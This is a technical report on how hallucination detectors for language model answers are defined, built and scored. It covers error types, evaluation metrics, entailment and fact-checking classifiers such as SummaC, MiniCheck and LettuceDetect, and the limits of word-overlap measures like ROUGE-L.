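# Evaluating hallucination detectors for language model outputs across error types

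## What a hallucination detector does and how it is scored

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. A hallucination detector is any system that takes a language model's answer, with or without other text, and predicts whether it contains a given kind of error. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others are general language models prompted to give a verdict. A company might run a detector on every reply from its support chatbot, and a research group might run one on thousands of stored answers to compare how often two models err.

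In this report, an answer's source is the text it should be based on, such as a retrieved document or a policy page. Many answers have no source. A claim is a statement in an answer that someone can check separately, and one sentence may contain several claims.

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original text, and now often covers any fluent factual mistake. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, illustrate the resulting confusion with a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street. A model reads the passage and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-ended question answering might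 call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose stating beforehand what counts as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, make a similar point about detectors. They argue that whether something counts as a hallucination depends on the combination of input, output, evidence and unit of judgement, so a detector's score describes its performance under one such combination.

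### Three errors and where the evidence lies

A fabrication is a claim that the model invented and that neither the source nor known fact supports. The evidence for checking it comes from the source if there is one, and otherwise from facts about the world. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) prints, as one of its benchmark examples, an answer that names three great inventions of the twentieth century: the airplane, the automobile and the "chromoflare device". The chromoflare device does not exist, but nothing in the answer's wording indicates that.

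An instruction violation is a failure to meet an explicit requirement in the prompt, whether or not the answer is true. The evidence for judging it is the prompt itself. In another of their examples, a user asks about biosensors and demands output without any whitespace, but the model returns an ordinary sentence with spaces. A grader can mark that answer wrong without knowing anything about biosensors.

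A self-contradiction is a pair of statements in the same output that cannot both be true, so it can be detected from the output alone. In one document from the same collection, a novel's origin is first a promise to a dying man and then, a few lines later, a bet between two friends. A reader who has never heard of the novel can tell that at least one of these statements is wrong, but not which one.

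Published taxonomies divide hallucinations into narrower categories. Liu and Xue's group use five types, adopted from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Logical inconsistency and instruction inconsistency correspond to self-contradiction and instruction violation. Context inconsistency covers claims that conflict with the source or go beyond it. Factual fabrication covers invented or unverifiable claims, and factual contradiction covers misstatements of recorded facts, such as an answer that the euro area has 19 member states when the correct number is 20. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven categories, including missing information and pointless repetition.

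Not everyone counts instruction violations as hallucinations. Liu, Gangal and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for a wrong picture of the world, and a model can have the right picture and still ignore what the user asked for. That seems a fair distinction about causes, but it changes little for people who have to catch bad answers. They do need to check whether a reported "hallucination rate" includes instruction violations, since it may or may not.

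### A cancelled order

This reference uses one example throughout. The source is a shop's policy page, which reads, "Orders cancelled after 30 days are charged a fee." A customer who cancelled on day 45 asks whether they have to pay. The prompt limits the model to two sentences.

| Answer | Error | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you have to pay a fee. You cancelled on day 45, and the shop charges one after 30 days." | None | – |
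| "Yes, you have to pay a $15 fee. You cancelled on day 45, and the shop charges one after 30 days." | Fabrication: the amount | The policy page |
| "Yes, you have to pay a fee. The shop charges one on orders cancelled after 30 days. You cancelled on day 45." | Instruction violation: three sentences | The prompt |
| "A fee applies because you cancelled on day 45. You owe nothing." | Self-contradiction | The answer itself |

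The last answer has a second error, since "You owe nothing" contradicts the policy page. Errors often occur together, and a single answer could contain all three: "A $15 fee applies. You cancelled on day 45. You owe nothing."

For that reason, Liu and colleagues, in their study of decision models, treat each error type as a separate yes-or-no question. An item labeled "no" lacks that error but may contain any of the others. From here on, "sound" means free of the error the detector is meant to detect. The three-sentence answer is sound for a fabrication detector but faulty for a detector of instruction violations.

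### Faithfulness and factual correctness

An answer is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, and factually correct if its claims are true, whether or not the source supports them. An answer with one of these properties usually has the other, so the two are easy to confuse.

If the shop's fee happened to be $15, the second answer in the table would be true. It would still be unfaithful because the policy page gives no amount, and a detector that has only that page should flag it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found true but unfaithful statements in real summaries. One news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London never mentioned the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and a model's summary both correctly gave it as 2016.

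An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where they took place according to the document. Answering "Paris" is unfaithful even though it is true, and the faithful answer, "Mars", is false.

Whether a true addition counts as an error is a policy choice, and researchers have chosen differently. Maynez and colleagues accepted background knowledge that improved a summary. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call a summary with a true addition accurate but inconsistent, and count it as an error because summarizers of the time were mostly wrong when they added anything. Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of the additions in their sample of one-sentence news summaries were erroneous. I would not rely on that figure today.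 Even in their sample, the models with the most pretraining had the largest share of true additions, so absence from the source is probably a weaker sign of falsehood now than it was in 2020. Xu and colleagues count unsupported information as an error when the task demands strict adherence to a text, but not when the user wants new information. The shop's task demands strict adherence, so unsupported information is an error there.

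Older papers may define terms differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some authors use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, which this report calls "faithfulness".

### From a score to a verdict

Many detectors give a score, commonly between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the error is more likely. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and any answer that scores above it is flagged. If a fabrication detector gives the error-free shop answer 0.30 and the answer with the invented $15 fee 0.70, a threshold of 0.5 separates them. At 0.8 the detector misses the invented fee, and at 0.2 it flags both answers. Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms but does not make the detector better at telling the two answers apart.

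Liu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 throughout. Others tune the threshold on labelled examples, so it matters where those examples come from. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) distinguishes between setting a separate threshold for each dataset and using a single threshold for all of them. Separate thresholds require labelled answers from the setting where the detector will be used, and a new deployment may have none.

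### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Take 100 answers, of which 20 are faulty. A detector flags 25 of them, and 15 of those flags are right.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound answers | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Nearly every figure in the literature on detectors is some combination of the four inner numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
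|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of faulty answers that the detector catches | 15/20 = 75% |
| False-negative rate | Share of faulty answers that it misses | 5/20 = 25% |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound answers that it flags | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are right | 15/25 = 60% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of sound answers passed | (75% + 87.5%)/2 = 81% |
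| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the labels beyond what chance would give | 0.57 |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 85% here, but a detector that never flags anything would reach 80% on the same answers. The balanced accuracy of such a detector would be 50%, the same as guessing. This is the main reason researchers prefer balanced accuracy when faulty answers are rare.

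Precision and F1 can fall sharply when prevalence, the share of all answers that contain the error, is low. Suppose the same detector checks 2,000 answers, of which only 40, or one in fifty, are faulty. It catches 30 of these and also flags 245 of the 1,960 sound answers. Recall, false-positive rate and balanced accuracy are unchanged, but precision drops from 60% to 11%, so about nine flags in ten are now false alarms, and F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.19.

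F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. This report treats a faulty answer as positive, but some benchmarks, including the one in *SummaC*, treat a consistent answer as positive. Under that convention, the detector in the table has an F1 of 0.90 with the same verdicts. Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, doesn't depend on which class is positive, but it still varies with prevalence.

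Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a somewhat different argument for balanced accuracy, based on using a detector to compare models. The share of answers a detector flags equals recall times the true error rate, plus the false-positive rate times the share of correct answers. With the table's figures, this is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.25, which overestimates the true error rate of 20%. If two chatbots' true error rates differ by 10 points, the shares flagged will differ by 10 × (0.75 − 0.125), or 6.25 points. The multiplier, recall minus the false-positive rate, is known as Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is J rescaled as (J + 1)/2. The detector with the highest balanced accuracy therefore preserves the most of any real difference, provided that its recall and false-positive rate are the same for both chatbots.

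The argument is sound for that purpose, but not for every other one. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. Judge A catches 63 and raises 133 false alarms; Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge. Yet A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms, so a team that has a person read every flagged reply might well prefer B. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the raw counts beside any single number.

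Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can also make opposite kinds of errors. On answers checked against a source, Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 82.7% for both a Perplexity decision model, which picks a verdict without writing text, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Sol. The Perplexity model missed 31.5% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

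Researchers mostly use Cohen's kappa to measure how much two people agree when they label the same answers, though some also report it for detectors. It corrects for agreement expected by chance. Someone who flagged 25 of the 100 answers at random would match the labels 65% of the time on average. The detector matched them 85% of the time, so its kappa is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.57. Kappa also depends on prevalence, and it falls to 0.16 when one answer in fifty contains a hallucination.

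### Ranking and calibration

All the measures so far need a threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. The 100 answers above contain 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one faulty and one sound answer. An AUROC of 1 means that the detector ranks every pair correctly, and random scores would give 0.5.

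A detector can rank answers well and still classify them badly. If it gave every sound answer 0.6 and every faulty one 0.9, it would have a perfect AUROC, but at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag every answer. Opitz found milder cases of this in practice when he tested eleven scoring methods on nine datasets, fitting each method's decision rule on eight datasets and testing it on the ninth. BARTScore, an automatic text-comparison metric, had an AUROC of 0.735 on one set of summaries but classified only 22% of them correctly using the rule fitted on the other datasets. The method that ranked third by average AUROC came first by average accuracy.

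A detector is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (2023) gives the example of a score of 0.2, which from a well-calibrated model means a 20% chance that the item belongs to the positive class. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts verdicts into bins by the detector's confidence in them, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A bin of 100 verdicts at 0.90 confidence, 80 of them right, has a gap of 0.10. A low error doesn't prove that a detector is useful. A detector that gave each of the 100 answers in the table a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, since 20 of them are faulty, but it would catch none of those 20 at a threshold of 0.5.

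## How entailment and fact-checking classifiers work

Most small detectors that compare an answer with a source are based on a task called natural language inference, or NLI. The task is to decide whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). An entailment classifier is a small model trained to do this. It outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, one for each label, rather than text.

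Suppose the premise is the shop's policy, "Orders cancelled after 30 days are charged a fee." It entails "An order cancelled on day 45 incurs a fee", contradicts "Cancelling is free at any time" and is neutral towards "The fee is $15". The order of the two texts matters. In an example from the documentation for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, a detector described below, the premise "A person on a horse jumps over a broken down airplane" supports "A person is outdoors, on a horse". The second sentence doesn't support the first, because a person can be outdoors on a horse without jumping over an airplane.

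Such a classifier can serve as a detector by taking the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. The simplest hallucination score is 1 minus the probability of entailment, which treats neutral and contradiction alike. That suits the shop, where any unsupported amount is an error, but some tasks need to distinguish the two. In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) entered a scientific question answering competition whose three labels were entailment, contradiction and unverifiable. They fine-tuned a DeBERTa-V3-large classifier, already trained on five NLI datasets, on the competition's examples. It reached the highest weighted F1 on the public leaderboard and did better than prompting large language models.

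Early attempts to detect hallucinations with entailment classifiers failed. Laban and colleagues report that one group used a classifier to pick the best of several summaries and ended up with more errors than before. Another group found that an off-the-shelf classifier judged the consistency of summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Laban and colleagues attributed these failures to the length of the texts, since NLI datasets consist mostly of single sentences, while a source may be a long article. In one of their examples, no sentence of the source supports the last of a summary's three sentences, yet a classifier given both full texts assigned entailment a probability of 0.91.

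### Scoring a long answer in pieces

Their remedy, SummaC, keeps the classifier and changes what goes into it:

1. Split the source into M chunks, which may be single sentences, and the answer into N sentences.
2. Run the classifier on every pair and record the probability E(i, j) that chunk i entails answer sentence j.
3. For each answer sentence, keep the highest score that any chunk gives it.
4. Combine these N scores into one, using either the mean or the minimum.

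As formulas:

mean score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

minimum score = minⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

These are support scores, so a low value signals an error. For the summary that had received 0.91, the sentence-by-sentence scores were as follows.

| | Answer sentence 1 | Answer sentence 2 | Answer sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
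| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The mean of the bottom row is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67, and the minimum is 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the mean passes this summary and the minimum flags it. SummaC uses the mean, which dilutes a single error more as answers get longer. For example, nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 average 0.89. The minimum avoids this, but a single wrongly low score is enough to flag the whole answer. If the classifier wrongly scored 5% of supported sentences below the threshold, independently of one another, the minimum would flag 40% of ten-sentence answers in which every sentence is supported.

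Splitting the texts into smaller chunks usually improved accuracy. With a classifier trained on MNLI, a standard NLI dataset, Laban and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on single sentences. Pairing each summary sentence with two neighbouring source sentences gave 71.2%, perhaps because a summary sentence often merges facts from more than one place. Splitting only the source gave only 58.7%, since one source sentence rarely supports an entire summary. The gain also depended on the classifier, as one that had also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset, scored 72.1% on both whole texts and single sentences.

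Laban and colleagues also built a version that replaces the maximum with a small trained layer. For each summary sentence, the layer receives a histogram of the scores from all source sentences, so one stray high score counts for less. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

Checking each of M document sentences against each of N summary sentences takes M × N runs of the classifier instead of one, so a 33-sentence article and a three-sentence summary need 99 runs. On the same graphics processor (GPU), SummaC processed about 435 documents a minute, compared with 6,200 for a classifier that took each document in one pass.

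### Detection on a laptop

In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested how well such methods work on an ordinary laptop processor. They used HaluEval, a benchmark covering question answering, dialogue and summarization, in which roughly half of the answers are false ones that ChatGPT was asked to write. For each task, they chose thresholds on 1,000 examples and tested on another 2,000.

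The study compared four detectors. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the source and the answer share in the same order. Semantic similarity turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the two lists. BERTScore compares the texts' individual tokens (words or parts of words), using embeddings that reflect context. The fourth detector was an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters. Its premise was the first 800 characters of the source and some of the question or conversation. An ensemble took a weighted average of the entailment and semantic-similarity scores.

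| Detector | AUROC, questions | AUROC, dialogue | AUROC, summaries | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 | about 900 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 | about 58 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 | about 62 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 | about 3.9 |
| Ensemble | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 | about 3.7 |

The ensemble's lead was statistically significant on questions and dialogue, but not on summaries. Its score of 0.873 on questions calls for some caution because 60% of the ensemble's weight there went to similarity to the source. Faujdar and Kadvani counted high similarity as a sign of hallucination because ChatGPT's false answers tend to resemble the source more than its true ones do. In a deployment where correct answers are closer to the source than false ones, this signal would rate the correct answers as more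 likely to be hallucinated.

On questions, the entailment classifier tended to flag correct answers that were only a word or a name, such as "two", because they gave it little to match with the source. It also tended to pass fluent, made-up answers, such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". Of the answers it flagged, 86.5% were false, but it caught only 62.5% of all false answers.

On summaries, every method performed close to chance. BERTScore had the highest F1, 0.658, because it flagged nearly everything and about half of the summaries were false. The errors may have been too subtle, often a single changed fact in a long and otherwise faithful summary. Truncation may also explain the result, because the median source had 3,458 characters and the entailment classifier received only the first 800, which left out most of the evidence.

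Faujdar and Kadvani tested the second explanation by changing the cut-off. AUROC rose from 0.507 with 400 characters to 0.567 with 800 and 0.629 with 1,600, then fell to 0.577 with 3,200. At 3,200 characters, the typical premise was 629 tokens long, more than the 512 the classifier's configuration allows. They then removed the cut-off and used SummaC-style scoring with 800-character chunks, which gave an AUROC of 0.683 using the mean over sentences and 0.633 using the minimum. Truncation therefore explained much of the failure, though summaries stayed well behind the other tasks.

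The mean sentence score ranked summaries better than the minimum, which is a little surprising because a false summary often had only one altered fact. The classifier probably gave low scores to enough supported sentences to make the minimum noisy.

Chunking ran the classifier about twenty times as often as the single-pass version, which scored 2,000 summaries in about nine minutes. At the same speed, chunking would need roughly three hours. That is fast enough for checking stored answers overnight but too slow for a live chatbot on the same machine. The chunking results come from one random split of the data and have no error bars. Faujdar and Kadvani didn't tune the chunk size, so tuning it might improve the results.

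### Classifiers trained to check facts

A fact-checking classifier is a small model trained to predict whether a document supports a claim. Many start from the same kinds of network as entailment classifiers and differ mainly in their training data and outputs.

| Detector | Size | Main training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million parameters | 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks | One score per answer, averaged over its sentences |
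| HHEM-2.1-Open | About 110 million | Not stated; the first HHEM used NLI, fact-verification and paraphrase data | One score for the whole answer |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 14,000 synthetic and 21,000 NLI examples | One score per sentence |
| LettuceDetect-large (2025) | 396 million | Human-marked answers from RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 | One probability per token |

AlignScore, from 2023, relies on the quantity and variety of its training data. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe how its developers converted datasets for NLI, question answering, paraphrase, summarization and other tasks into pairs of a context and a claim. Some datasets had yes-or-no labels, while others had the three NLI labels or a graded score, so the model has a separate output layer for each format. To score a text, AlignScore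 splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens. Like SummaC, it then takes each output sentence's highest score across the chunks and averages these scores over the sentences.

Wang and colleagues found that much of AlignScore's training data did not help. False claims were generated by hiding the correct answer to a question and having a model fill the gap. The model sometimes filled in the correct answer, so a true claim was labeled false. AlignScore also handled small changes badly. Changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" barely moved the score, from 0.99 to 0.97, but rewriting "2,000 ft" as "2000 ft" lowered it from 0.98 to 0.02. Wang and colleagues' successor, LIM-RA, uses about a tenth of the data after cleaning, along with synthetic examples of altered names and numbers. Average AUROC over four benchmarks rose from 79.6% to 83.1%. Most of that gain came before the synthetic examples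 were added, although LIM-RA also starts from a different base model.

HHEM, short for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents. It takes the source and the whole answer together and returns a number from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). The first version, from 2023, could take only 512 tokens for the source and answer combined. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that version 2.0 removed this limit in April 2024. *HHEM 2.1* also compares the first version with version 2.1 on a summary of a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The passage does not name the director or writer, but the summary said that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. The first version scored the summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. Linklater did direct the film, but HHEM measures whether the source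 supports the answer, not whether the answer is true.

Vectara offers two versions. HHEM-2.1-Open is free to download, works only in English and, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, builds on Google's FLAN-T5-base model. HHEM-2.3 is available only through Vectara's paid service and covers 11 languages. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the two. On summaries of media interviews, the free version's balanced accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% when the source exceeded 4,608 characters, while the commercial version stayed at about 78%. On summaries of council meetings, both versions did better with longer sources. Vectara sells the commercial version and so has an interest in the result, and anyone using the free version should test it on sources as long as the ones they usually work with.

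### How MiniCheck's makers built its training data

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) took the opposite approach to AlignScore and trained on a small set of difficult examples. They argued that existing classifiers overlook individual facts within a sentence and struggle when the evidence for a fact lies in two places. They had language models write the examples because human-labelled examples of real errors are expensive.

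Their first method starts with a claim written by a person. In the shop example, the claim might be "The customer owes a fee and will get the refund by card."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts: the customer owes a fee, and the refund goes to a card.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the fee, these might be "The customer cancelled on day 45" and "The shop charges a fee after 30 days."
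3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences in its own words. The document and the claim form a "supported" example.
4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence missing. Without the cancellation date, nothing shows that the customer owes a fee, so the new pair is "unsupported". A further check by GPT-4 removes cases where the remaining material still implies the fact.
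5. The facts are recombined into shorter claims, each paired with every version of the document. The document without the date still supports "The refund goes to a card", but no claim that includes the fee.

The last step puts the same document in the training set with both labels, and does the same with the claim. A classifier can't label these examples correctly just by judging whether the document and claim are about the same topic.

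The second method starts from documents written by people, which are more realistic. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence, and Tang and colleagues split that sentence into facts as in the first method. They then delete the sentences in that third of the document one at a time, checking after each deletion which facts still have support. They also pair each summary sentence with the other two thirds of the document, which sometimes support it indirectly.

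The two methods produced about 7,000 examples each. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI, an NLI dataset of deliberately difficult cases, and merged its "contradiction" and "neutral" labels into "unsupported". In a check of 80 examples, the synthetic labels matched the annotators' agreed verdict in 80% of cases for the first method and 78% for the second. Individual annotators matched it in 85% and 88% of cases.

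The data still made a large difference. The best MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on a collection of ten datasets, but 59.9% when Tang and colleagues trained it on the ANLI examples alone. The elaborate procedure seems to matter too. When they simply asked GPT-4 for documents that did or did not support a claim, or for summaries with errors inserted, the resulting models failed to learn the intended skills. One did worse than chance on held-out examples from the first method.

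MiniCheck checks each sentence of an answer without the sentences around it, so the noun that "it" refers to may be missing when it checks a sentence such as "It applies after 30 days". Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite sentences so that they made sense alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but did not improve accuracy. They suspect that the classifiers can already infer the missing context from the document, and that longer and more complex answers may still need the rewriting. Splitting sentences into separate facts before checking them did not help MiniCheck's best model either, and it took two to four times as much computation. There is now a larger version, MiniCheck-7B.

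### Marking the unsupported words

A reader can't tell from a single score which part of an answer is wrong. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) gives every token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 form a span, which an interface can highlight. In the shop's faulty answer, the detector would ideally highlight only "$15".

The model takes the source, question and answer together, up to 4,096 tokens, so most retrieved documents don't need to be split. Its training data comes from RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported words in answers by six language models. One answer about quartiles, for example, has "highest 75%" where the source has "lowest 75%" or "highest 25%". RAGTruth divides errors into four types, but Kovács and Recski used only two labels, supported and unsupported. The larger of their two models had an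 F1 of 79.2% for deciding whether an answer contained any error and 58.9% for the much harder task of marking the right characters. The models process 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU.

Others have extended the approach to more languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports support for seven languages and adds Danish and Icelandic. The current version of LettuceDetect dates from July 2026. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained it on program code, developer tool output and structured documents as well as ordinary text. It comes as a 307-million-parameter token classifier and as a two-billion-parameter generative model that lists the unsupported spans and the type of each error. The generative model accepts up to 32,768 tokens and was more accurate on every kind of source they tested.

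### HaluGate, a deployed pipeline

In December 2025, vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, described HaluGate, a pipeline that combines several of these parts. It checks a model's replies against the results of tools the model has called. In vLLM's example, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model replies that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

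HaluGate's first classifier uses only the user's prompt to predict whether the reply will need fact-checking. Poems, opinions and programming tasks skip the remaining steps. For other prompts, a token-level detector modelled on LettuceDetect marks suspicious spans, using a stricter threshold of 0.8. An entailment classifier then compares each span with the tool's result. If it finds entailment, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. A neutral result counts as medium severity and a contradiction as high. The operator can block the reply, add a warning or only log the problem.

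HaluGate's whole check typically adds 76 milliseconds, and 162 in slow cases, which is short compared with the seconds a model takes to write a reply. If no tool has supplied any facts, HaluGate can only label the reply as unverified.

vLLM added the entailment step because the token-level detector alone had an F1 of 59%. It missed nearly half of the hallucinated text, and about a third of its flags were wrong. The second step can remove false alarms, but it can't recover anything that the detector missed. Even if it removed every false alarm and no correct flag, F1 would rise only to about 69%. vLLM's announcement gives no accuracy figure for the two steps together.

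vLLM had first tried to do everything with one model that would sort each token into five classes, including supported, contradiction and fabrication. That model reached an F1 of only 21.7%, and vLLM concluded that token-level classification "simply cannot distinguish why something is wrong". Later results suggest that this was too pessimistic. Kovács and colleagues scored their detectors a second time, giving credit for a span only if its type was also right (contradiction, unsupported addition or invented reference). The generative model's F1 fell from 0.689 to 0.585.

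KR Labs' small classifiers did worse at labeling error types, and they also split the work in two. According to KR Labs' *lettucedect-v2-taxonomy-head*, one model finds the spans, and another compares each span with written descriptions of the error types and picks the closest. The second model chose the right type for 82% of spans when given the correct span, but the two models together had an F1 of only 0.461. These figures are not directly comparable with vLLM's, because the data and the categories differ. Most of the errors also came from a language model instructed to insert a particular type, which may make the type easier to recognize than in ordinary answers.

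### What the comparison leaves out

An entailment or fact-checking classifier compares a document with a claim, so it can only find errors that show up in that comparison. The shop's prompt allowed two sentences, and the faulty answer has three. Between them, the policy page and the customer's message support everything in that answer, so a perfect fact-checking classifier would pass it. Detectors that score sentences separately don't even take the number of sentences into account.

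A classifier can miss conflicts within an answer in the same way. It may catch "You owe nothing" because that statement conflicts with the policy page. But suppose an answer says first that refunds take three days and then that they take ten, and the page doesn't mention refunds. The classifier would label both statements neutral. It might flag them as unsupported, but it would not report that they contradict each other.

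Leaving out the prompt also causes false alarms. The error-free answer states that the customer cancelled on day 45. This fact comes from the customer's message, not the policy page, so a detector that has only the page as its premise could reasonably flag the sentence. Adding the customer's message to the premise solves this, and LettuceDetect already takes the question as input.

The problem is worse when the user asks for something new. Kovács and colleagues tested detectors on proposed changes to program code, half of which contained errors. MiniCheck-7B caught every faulty answer, but only half of its flags were correct, so it flagged nearly everything. HHEM-2.1-Open caught 86%, also with half of its flags correct. Most of the false alarms were correct new lines of code that were justified by the user's request but did not appear in the existing files.

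A developer can build the missing comparisons by hand, for instance by pairing each requirement in the prompt with the answer, or each sentence of the answer with every other sentence. The number of sentence pairs grows quickly with the length of the answer. A ten-sentence answer has 45 pairs, or 90 if the classifier runs on each pair in both directions.

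## Why word overlap misleads cheap detectors

The simplest way to compare an answer with its source is to count the words they share. This count is somewhat informative, because an answer that copies the source is usually faithful and an invented detail often adds words that the source lacks. But one added word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a faithful paraphrase may share no words with the source. Several entailment classifiers, which are meant to avoid this problem, have also learned to rely on shared words.

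### Calculating ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L, a standard overlap measure from summarization research, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the source m words and the answer n words, then:

precision = L/n

recall = L/m

ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n)

ROUGE's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A shop's policy, "Orders cancelled after 30 days are charged a fee", has nine words. The false answer "Orders cancelled after 30 days are not charged a fee" has ten, including all nine of the policy's words in order, so it scores 2 × 9/(9 + 10) = 0.95. "You will pay extra if you cancel on day 45" follows from the policy but scores 0 because it shares no exact words with it. Some versions of ROUGE match "cancel" with "cancelled" and "day" with "days", but this raises the score only to 0.21.

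| Answer | Does the policy support it? | L | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orders cancelled after 30 days are not charged a fee." | No | 9 | 0.95 |
| "Orders cancelled after 10 days are charged a fee." | No | 8 | 0.89 |
| "Orders cancelled after 60 days are charged a fee." | Yes | 8 | 0.89 |
| "Orders are charged a fee." | No | 5 | 0.71 |
| "The fee is $15." | No | 1 | 0.15 |
| "You will pay extra if you cancel on day 45." | Yes | 0 | 0 |

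The 10-day and 60-day answers have the same ROUGE-L score, so no threshold on that score can separate them. The 60-day answer follows from the policy, since anyone who cancels after 60 days has also cancelled after 30. The 10-day answer doesn't follow, because it implies a charge for cancelling on day 15, and the policy has no such charge.

A long source also lowers ROUGE-L. If a ten-word answer is copied exactly from a 500-word policy page, its ROUGE-L is only 2 × 10/510 = 0.04. Precision avoids this because it is 1 for any copied answer, regardless of the page's length. But it is also 1 for "Orders are charged a fee", which uses only words from the page but drops the 30-day condition.

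### Misses and false alarms

A detector that flags answers with low overlap is right in two of four situations.

| | The source supports the answer | The source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | Correct pass: "Orders cancelled after 30 days are charged a fee." | Miss: "Orders cancelled after 30 days are not charged a fee." |
| Low overlap | False alarm: "You will pay extra if you cancel on day 45." | Correct flag: "The fee is $15." |

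The misses come from small edits that greatly change the meaning, such as an added "not", a changed number, a dropped condition or swapped roles. For example, if a record contains "The customer was refunded by the shop", the false answer "The customer refunded the shop" scores 0.83, while the true answer "The shop refunded the customer" scores 0.50, because turning a passive sentence into an active one changes the word order.

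*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) similarly found that word-overlap scores did not cleanly separate faithful from hallucinated answers to financial questions. A quarter of the faithful answers scored below 0.150 and another quarter scored above 0.908, since some paraphrased the source loosely and others nearly quoted it. The middle half of the hallucinated answers scored between 0.241 and 0.453. A detector that flagged everything below 0.453 would catch three-quarters of the hallucinations but also flag at least a quarter of the faithful answers.

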